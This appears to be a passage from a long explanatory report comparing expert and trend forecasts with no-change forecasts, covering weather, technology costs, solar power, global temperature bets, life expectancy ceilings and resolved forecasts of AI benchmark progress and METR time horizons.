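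The seasonal average is hard to beat when forecasting weather three to four weeks ahead. In ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rain or snow in real time, and the organisers score them against that average. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that 42 teams took part in the first six months. Only five of the leading models beat the seasonal average at both three and four weeks in autumn 2025, and seven did so the following winter. The most successful model, MicroDuet, uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it beat the uncorrected forecasts for all three quantities. The best purely data-driven model was clearly better than the physics model only for rain and snow.

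Weather forecasters can also predict some turning points. ECMWF reported in 2025 that its seasonal forecasts had done well at predicting the Pacific's change from El Niño to La Niña the previous year. A no-change forecast of sea temperatures would have missed it. ECMWF also found that its advantage over no-change forecasts was growing for forecasts several weeks ahead.

This success depends on conditions that epidemic and conflict forecasters mostly lack. Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, and satellites, balloons and ground stations measure its current state in detail. Forecasters also learn within days whether they were right, so they can test a change to a model on thousands of cases. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that errors in its temperature and wind speed forecasts fell 10% after improvements in late 2024. AI weather models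 don't need built-in equations, but they learn from detailed records of past weather, which scientists reconstruct by combining measurements with a physics model.

Epidemic forecasters, by contrast, work from late and incomplete case reports, and people may change their behaviour in response to a forecast. Conflict forecasters have few outbreaks of war to learn from.

### Judging forecasts at turning points

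Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring forecasters only on the weeks when something changed can reward people who constantly predict dramatic changes. Suppose weekly deaths are 100 in 95 weeks out of 100 and jump to 200 in five separate weeks. Someone who predicts 200 every week has no error in the five surge weeks, while the no-change forecast misses by 100 in each. Over all 100 weeks, that person's average error is 95, compared with about 10 for the no-change forecast, even counting its misses of 100 in the week after each surge.

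As with recessions, asking only for the most likely outcome can hide what a forecaster knows. Suppose another forecaster gives a 30% chance of a surge in ten of the weeks and a 2% chance in the other 90. Surges occur in three of those ten weeks and two of the other 90. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.041, compared with 0.050 for always answering "no". A hospital that prepared only in the ten higher-risk weeks would be ready for three of the five surges. But in a yes-or-no contest, the forecaster would answer "no" every week, as the no-change forecast does, because they never think a surge is more likely than not.

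## Long records of technology, climate and life expectancy

Some quantities move mainly in one direction for decades. Solar panels have become cheaper since the 1950s, the world has warmed since about 1970, and life expectancy in the longest-lived countries has risen since the 1840s. No-change forecasts of the level of such quantities usually do badly over long horizons, as they did for American consumer spending. Experts and trend forecasts are more closely matched, and which does better depends on whether the trend lasts.

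### Two models of falling costs

Forecasters of technology costs mostly use one of two rules. Moore's law, in its general form, says that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, says that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, w is about 0.32. When cumulative production grows by 40% a year, the cost then falls by about 10% a year. The two rules therefore give the same forecast unless production growth speeds up or stalls.

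Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several variants on past costs. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecasts best, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one rule predicted costs that were too low for a technology, the other usually did too, so using both gives little protection when a trend changes.

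Farmer and Lafond tested the simpler rule by treating costs as a random walk with drift. For each year in their records, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as expected in theory, but were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. Using up to 16 years of history instead of five reduced the errors, which suggests that most of the trends were fairly stable.

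They also found that technologies that improve faster have larger random shocks. On their fitted line, a technology with a drift of 10% a year has a volatility of about 10%. The rule for when drift matters then implies that a trend forecast needs about one year of data to beat a no-change forecast, or somewhat more if shocks tend to continue.

### Experts against the models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared both rules with experts' estimates for six energy technologies. They tested forecasts based on information from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' medians were closer to those costs than the experts' medians, and the models' ranges included them more often. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For 2030, the experts generally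 gave narrower ranges than the models, though the experts' record gave little reason for more confidence.

This is good evidence for extending a cost trend once one exists. It is less relevant to new technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source for these, because nobody has collected cost data yet. Experts may also know about an obstacle that past costs don't reflect. Gambhir (2021) mentions material shortages and physical limits on efficiency as reasons a fall in costs might stop.

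The direction of the experts' bias also depends on the technology. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, which means the experts expected too much progress.

### Official forecasts of solar power

The world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2009. That year the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, predicted 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 1,865 gigawatts at the end of 2024. Greenpeace's 2009 forecast for 2030, 921 gigawatts, was also far too low.

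The IEA did predict a large rise, but its forecast implied average installations of only 10.5 gigawatts a year, not much more than the roughly 7 gigawatts in 2009. That was close to a no-change forecast of yearly installations. The world installed about 450 gigawatts in 2024.

The next table applies three kinds of persistence forecast to the 2009 figures. Capacity grew by 42% a year from 2004, when it was about 4 gigawatts, to 2009.

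| What stays the same after 2009 | Forecast for 2024 (gigawatts) | Compared with the outcome of 1,865 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 23 | 81 times too low |
| Yearly installations | 128 | 15 times too low |
| Percentage growth | 4,400 | 2.4 times too high |

Constant percentage growth is much more accurate than "no change" if we compare ratios. In gigawatts, however, it misses by about 2,500, while "no change" misses by 1,842. An exponential forecast can get the direction right and still have a large absolute error if growth slows even moderately, as it did here.

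Cost forecasters made a similar mistake. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy models have consistently underestimated the amount of renewable power and overestimated its cost. Farmer and Lafond's trend forecast did better, but it was also too cautious. A solar module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and extending the 10% yearly decline gives $0.27 in 2024, with a 95% range of about $0.06 to $1.24 under their model. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars, which is just above the bottom of that range.

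### Technologies that did not take off

Solar power is easy to choose as an example in hindsight. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By 2013, solar modules were about 2,300 times cheaper than in 1956 after inflation, while American nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in the late 1950s had almost no cost data for predicting which technology would become cheaper.

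Farmer and Lafond also selected their sample with hindsight. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. They were open about this, since they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they needed the whole record to identify them, and a forecaster at the time would not have had it. Their results therefore show how well a trend forecast does for a technology that keeps improving, not how likely a new technology is to keep improving.

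Even the original 66 are a favourable sample, because the data came from whatever cost records the researchers could find, and products that never reach the market leave none. In the 1960s, the US aviation regulator expected a market for 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. Airliners became much faster from the 1930s to the late 1950s, but most still cruise at about the speed of the first successful jets. A no-change forecast of airliner speed made in 1960 would have been more accurate than extrapolating the trend or trusting the experts.

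Forecasts of nuclear power deployment were also too optimistic. The US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture as well. Including cases like these would make experts look less consistently cautious about technology and the no-change forecast look less consistently wrong.

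### The dispute over global temperature

Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009) make the case for a no-change forecast of the climate in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*. They used each year's global temperature from 1850 onwards as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead. The average error was under 0.1 °C at one year, 0.18 °C at 20 years and 0.24 °C at 50 years. They concluded that even perfect forecasts would be unlikely to help policymakers, because the no-change forecast's errors were so small.

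They compared the no-change forecast with warming of 0.3 °C per decade, a 1992 projection by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. For forecasts starting in each year from 1992 to 2008, the IPCC rate had 16% less error than the no-change forecast on surface temperatures and 5% less on satellite measurements. They also applied the IPCC rate to the years 1851 to 1975, and its errors were more than seven times those of the no-change forecast.

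The second test is weak evidence against the IPCC. The panel projected that rate for a period of high and rising greenhouse-gas emissions. Green and colleagues argue that a scientist in 1850 could have seen emissions growing exponentially and predicted the same warming, but exponential growth from a very low level adds little at first. The small average errors are weak evidence too, because most of the forecasts were for years before the rapid warming began. A change of half a degree may also matter a great deal to policymakers, even if it looks small on a graph.

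Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, tested more methods, including Holt's method, which extends the recent trend, and a neural network that used past temperatures and carbon dioxide emissions. The table shows average absolute errors in °C and the years forecast.

| Method | 10 years ahead, 1948–2007 | 10 years ahead, 1992–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1958–2007 | 20 years ahead, 1978–2007 |
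|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Recent trend (Holt) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Neural network with emissions | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Average of the statistical methods | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Met Office climate model | – | 0.13 | – | – |

The no-change forecast did badly once warming was under way, but it beat the trend forecast over the longer periods. Temperatures were fairly stable from about 1940 to 1970 and then began to rise, so a trend estimated before the change pointed the wrong way or was too flat. The network with emissions data did much better in the later 20-year test, possibly because it had information about the cause of the warming, but Fildes and Kourentzes found only limited evidence that emissions helped to predict temperature.

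They also found one result that strongly favours no change. In six individual places, the average forecast of several climate models had almost three times the no-change rule's error at ten years. These long simulations had not been restarted from current conditions, so they could begin with the wrong local temperature. The Met Office model in the table did start from current conditions, and its errors were also lower than the no-change rule's one to four years ahead.

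Temperatures since then have been closer to the forecasts of warming than to the no-change forecast. Fildes and Kourentzes put 2007 at 0.40 °C above the average for 1961 to 1990. For 2027, no change gives the same 0.40 °C, while the neural network with emissions predicted 0.75 °C and Holt's method 0.91 °C. The climate blog Moyhu's own estimate, in *December TempLS down 0.161°C; 2025 was second warmest year (just)* (2026), is that 2025 was already 1.02 °C above that average. The two datasets use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but the no-change forecast is much further off than Holt's. A second neural network, which used only past temperatures, predicted cooling to 0.05 °C, although it had been one of the most accurate methods in the 20-year tests.

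Green and colleagues forecast that every remaining year of this century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. On the same rough comparison, 2023, 2024 and 2025 were each 0.6 to 0.7 °C warmer than 2007, and 2008 was cooler than 2007, so the forecast seems to have failed in 2023, its fifteenth year. One unusually warm year does not explain the failure, since the WMO expects the years from 2015 to 2026 to be the 12 warmest on record (*State of the Climate Update for COP31*, 2026). The EU's climate monitor considers it virtually certain that 2026 will be more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026).

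### Armstrong's bet

Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who co-wrote the study, offered in 2007 to bet former US Vice President Al Gore $10,000 that temperatures would not rise over the next decade. Gore declined. Armstrong tracked the bet anyway with monthly satellite data, assigning Gore a forecast of 0.3 °C of warming per decade. *A Friendly Bet on Global Warming*, which Armstrong wrote at the halfway point, reports that he was ahead in 40 of 60 months. He had originally given himself "somewhat less than a 70 percent chance" of winning.

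Armstrong declared victory after ten years because the no-change forecast had been closer in more months. Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says* adds that the warming forecast had been closer in the last two years. Critics objected to the warming rate assigned to Gore. Moyhu (2018) notes that the IPCC's 2007 report projected about 0.2 °C per decade for surface temperatures, and disputes Armstrong's calculation of the trend.

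The rate matters because Armstrong won each month in which the temperature was below the halfway line between the two forecasts, and that line rose by 0.15 °C per decade. The satellite record shows warming of 0.16 °C per decade since 1979 (Spencer, 2025, *UAH v6.1 Global Temperature Update for October, 2025*). If that trend continued, each side would have a roughly even chance of winning. With the IPCC's rate of 0.2 °C per decade, the halfway line would have risen by only 0.10 °C per decade, giving the warming side a better chance.

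*Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021), a post on a blog by climate scientists, reported that by 2021 the satellite trend since 2007 had passed 0.3 °C per decade. Armstrong was still narrowly ahead on a count of months, but he had fallen behind on a similar measure using yearly temperatures. He had offered to extend the bet to 2027. In October 2025 the satellite temperature was 0.53 °C above its average for 1991 to 2020. Because 2007 is near the middle of that period, warming since the bet began is probably much closer to the 0.55 °C on Gore's line than to zero.

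People who expected warming to continue at a steady rate have won most of the bets that others accepted. Gavin lists several, including one that 2011 to 2020 would be warmer than the previous decade. Steady trends have also beaten forecasts of sudden change. William Connolley, an early contributor to the same blog, bet that Arctic sea ice would keep declining at its existing rate, and he won most of his bets against people who expected a collapse.

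Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended experts against Tetlock's findings, took the low-warming side of another bet. He wins if the average temperature for 2015 to 2029 is less than 0.05 °C above the average for 2000 to 2014. He risked $333 against his opponent's $1,000. Standup Economist's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026) shows Caplan well behind. Fifteen-year averages remove most of the noise that made Armstrong's monthly count so close.

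### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy offers a longer test of experts who predict that a trend will stop. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) tracks female life expectancy in whichever country had the highest each year. This record rose in a nearly straight line from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000, or by nearly three months a year.

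Experts repeatedly announced ceilings on life expectancy that were passed, on average, within about five years. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin put the limit at 64.75 years. Non-Māori women in New Zealand had already exceeded it by 1921, but Dublin did not have their figures. A ceiling is a forecast of no change once life expectancy reaches a certain level, and for most of the twentieth century, forecasting that the trend would continue was clearly better.

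Since then, the trend has weakened. Japanese women's life expectancy was 84.6 years in 2000 and 87.1 in 2024. Extending the old trend from 2000 gives about 90.4, which is 3.3 years too high, while a no-change forecast is 2.5 years too low. But the original trend was for the world record, and women in Hong Kong now live to about 88. On that measure, the trend forecast is still slightly more accurate.

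*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (Olshansky, Willcox and colleagues, 2024) finds that life expectancy has risen more slowly since 1990 in a group of mostly long-lived populations. *Cohort Mortality Forecasts Indicate Signs of Deceleration in Life Expectancy Gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) compares generations in 23 rich countries and estimates that gains for people born between 1939 and 2000 will be 37% to 52% slower than for those born earlier in the century. Most of these people are still alive, so this estimate is itself a forecast, and a medical breakthrough could prove it wrong.

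The rise in life expectancy slowed because much of it had come from preventing deaths in childhood, and in rich countries few such deaths remain to prevent. Further gains have to come mainly from keeping old people alive longer, and postponing a death at 85 adds far fewer years than preventing one at age two. Forecasters could have known this decades ago and still not known when the slowdown would begin, and those who predicted it in the 1920s were wrong for most of a century.

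## Resolved forecasts of AI capabilities

People who forecast scores on AI benchmarks have usually predicted too little progress, but their median forecasts have still mostly been closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast, because they predicted part of the rise. The record is short. Most of these forecasts were for one to three years ahead, whereas researchers can check forecasts of solar power or life expectancy over decades.

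### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The broadest test comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Those 38 covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

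The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

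Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred. MATH consists of mathematics contest problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
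|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are poor forecasts, but a no-change forecast would have given all four outcomes a probability of zero. The simple rules did well overall because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that changed slowly.

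A rough calculation shows how small errors on the other 34 questions could cancel out the forecasters' advantage on AI. If we treat the four AI outcomes as yes-or-no events, "always no" has a Brier score of 1 on each, or 4 in total. The superforecasters' total was 3.28, which is better by 0.72. Suppose the other questions were all about events that did not happen, so that "always no" scores zero on them. If the superforecasters had given each of those events a 15% chance, they would have added 0.0225 per question, or 0.77 in total, and lost to "always no" over the whole set. The specialists beat "always no" by 1.67 on the AI outcomes, so they could have given each of the other events up to a 22% chance before losing. The real questions were more varied, and many asked for a quantity.

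In climate technology, the participants instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. If the amount captured did not fall between 2022 and 2024, a no-change forecast would have missed by at most 0.01 million tonnes.

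The specialists predicted more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. A forecaster's overall score in this tournament is therefore a poor guide to how well they predict AI.

Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that after a year, scores were near or above the top of the range forecasters had thought possible. Experts he talked to had also expected less progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by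 the second year, while superforecasters still predicted too little progress.

This bias does not extend to everything about AI. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

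### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, can be compared directly with the no-change forecast because it gave respondents a starting value for each quantity. The 421 respondents predicted where five benchmarks and several other measures would stand at the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they seemed more likely than other groups to predict too much change in AI.

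The first four columns of the table come from the analysis by the research group Epoch AI, and the last two are calculated from them. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 means matching a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, OSWorld tests computer use, and FrontierMath tests very hard mathematics. Revenue is the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Public concern is the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

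| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of no change | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, older starting score | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, newer starting score | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | 20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
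| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 0.7 |
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $25.7bn | $14.4bn |
| Public concern | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.25 | 1.38 |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On public concern, its error was more than five times as large as that of the no-change forecast. The median respondent expected public concern to become five times as high, but it rose by about two-thirds.

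For SWE-bench Verified, how much the median forecast beat a no-change forecast by depends on the starting score. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, which raised the best known score from 55% to 71.7%. The median forecast's error was 73% smaller than the no-change forecast's when starting from 55%, but only 23% smaller when starting from 71.7%. With the higher starting score, anyone who predicted more than 90.1% did worse than no change. Some respondents expected the benchmark to reach its practical ceiling of around 90%.

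The starting values for other benchmarks were also debatable. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the organisers gave 35% as the record on Cybench because they did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Starting from 45% reduces the no-change forecast's error from 47 to 37 points, still well above the median forecast's 20. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and a no-change forecast starting from 24% misses by 16.7 points.

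A no-change forecast from that later starting score beats one group of forecasters. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 65.7% from 15 people, which was 25 points too high. The final score is fairly certain, since OpenAI reported 40.3% for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model, close to the 40.7% used to resolve the survey question. The starting score is less certain, because the 24% for o3 also came from OpenAI and Epoch AI's own tests of that model gave at most 18.7%.

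The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These probabilities have an average Brier score of 0.26, which is far better than the score of 1 for always answering "no" but about the same as the score for always answering 50%. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no result.

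Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which suggests that these respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well. On revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome.

A model that does well on one of the five benchmarks tends to do well on the others, so they are not independent tests. A single year of unusually fast or slow progress would therefore affect most of the table. Two of the outcomes are also hard to compare with their starting values. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

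### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest respondents volunteered through social media and a newsletter. A more carefully chosen group underestimated progress by more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

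Several of its forecasts already look much too low. The next table compares them with later results. The revenue forecast and the latest figures for FrontierMath and revenue come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems.

| Measure | Median forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|
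| FrontierMath | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% just after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon, 80% success | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3, by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

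AI passed the experts' 2030 forecast on FrontierMath more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030.

The LiveCodeBench forecast failed even faster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 soon after they gave it. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher, at 53%. But the 33% comes from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four leading models had each solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so they missed by three. Their forecast was still closer than a no-change forecast, which would have stayed at one problem.

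The METR forecasts are more recent, and they use the time horizon at 80% success instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians. Within three weeks, the record was more than double what a no-change forecast made on 20 April would have predicted.

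Checking forecasts before their deadlines tends to exaggerate how often they are too low. The top score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so a low forecast fails as soon as a model passes it, but nobody can be sure that a high one has failed until the deadline. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain mostly underestimates, though the early failures on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench are too large for this bias to matter much. The AI Digest survey avoids the bias because all its questions had the same deadline, and its results are more balanced. The median forecast was well below the outcome on two benchmarks, above it on one and almost exactly right on the other two.

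### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

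A delay from six months to 18 is not obviously small, since it means progress took three times as long as predicted. Company leaders also choose what to make predictions about and seldom give probabilities, so their predictions are hard to score the way a panel's are. Some of their statements were much too optimistic. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as writing in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Some panellists cited company leaders' failed predictions as a reason to expect slower progress.

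Todd's forecasts were above the panel's average but often still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Todd also predicted a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% at the end of 2026, which was passed a year early. A forecast of a six-hour METR time horizon at the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd reviewed five of the panel's forecasts. Three had outcomes that were within Todd's stated range or on course to be, and the other two forecasts were much too low.

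*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superhuman, was too fast overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to roughly 75%. Both worked on the scenario, so they were grading their own predictions.

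Well over half of the change that *AI 2027* predicted happened, so a no-change forecast would have done worse. Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average, though. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual annualised revenue at around $65 billion.

### Did forecasters stay too close to current levels?

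One explanation for low forecasts is anchoring, or starting from a known number and not moving far enough from it. If anchoring on the current value were the main cause, forecasters would predict too little change in almost everything. The AI Digest results only partly fit this pattern. From the starting values in the table, the median respondent predicted 98% of the rise on FrontierMath, 94% on RE-Bench, 74% on OSWorld, 57% on Cybench and 44% of the rise in revenue. But the median respondent also predicted 27% more improvement than occurred on SWE-bench Verified, even measured from the older score, and more than six times the actual rise in public concern.

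Out-of-date starting values explain some of the errors. The survey gave the Cybench record as 35%, but the true record was 45%. The median forecast was 62%, 27 points above the survey's figure. Adding 27 points to the true record instead would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

The survey's starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents who explained their forecasts seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is $11.2 billion below the actual total. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so the forecasts were too low mainly because respondents underestimated growth, not because the starting figure was out of date.

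The FrontierMath forecasts show how strongly a new result can affect forecasters. The median forecast was about 30% too low before o3's release and about 10% too high afterwards. Epoch AI's analyst also expected too much, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and later concluded that the prediction had given the sudden jump too much weight. The analyst and the forecasters who responded after o3's release extended a recent improvement too far, whereas anchoring on the current score would have made their forecasts too low.

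Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts. The low forecasts came mainly from respondents who stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend, and from others who expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking might attract scrutiny. On OSWorld, a model can do many of the tasks without using the graphical display, but people with low forecasts thought the tasks required an ability to interpret images, which language models often lacked.

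High forecasts were not always better reasoned. Some respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum, apparently without checking whether the benchmark had a maximum. On SWE-bench Verified, they argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%.

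Experts on the panel drew opposite conclusions from the same history. One thought progress since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another thought progress over the same period had been immense and that highly autonomous systems could follow. Panellists who expected AI to have less impact pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the decades that computers and the internet took to change people's lives. Many who gave low forecasts on unsolved mathematics problems relied on how rarely anyone had solved one.

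Todd gives two other reasons why the forecasts were too slow. The first is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster rate would last. Todd's forecasts were often about halfway between the slow and fast trends, and the fast one continued. Forecasting a rate between the two was reasonable at the time, since unusually fast growth often slows, as it does in national economies.

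The second was thinking about benchmark scores in percentage points. When scores are low, steady progress can look more like repeated doubling. If a score has gone from 5% to 10%, another five points gives 15%, but another doubling gives 20%. Someone who adds points is extending a trend, but will still predict too little progress while the doubling continues. Scores have to level off as they approach 100%, so the doubling cannot continue indefinitely.

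The panel's METR forecasts also look more like a slow trend than like anchoring on the current level. To grow from 1.5 hours in April to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of December, the time horizon would have to double about every 216 days. That is a little slower than the 196 days METR estimated over the whole record, and much slower than the 131 days it estimated since 2023. If the time horizon doubled every 131 days from April, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. METR fitted its doubling times to the time horizon at 50% success, so applying them to the 80% measure assumes both grow at the same rate.

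## Whether trend lines predict AI capability better

Extending past trends has predicted AI test results much better than assuming no change, but the usual trend lines have been too low since 2024. The longest-running example is METR's series of time horizons. METR estimates these from test results, so a forecast can miss because progress sped up or slowed down, or because the estimates are inaccurate.

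### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's 228 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR uses estimates for the other tasks. Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

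METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only 1.2 hours.

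A time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and AI systems usually finish them several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

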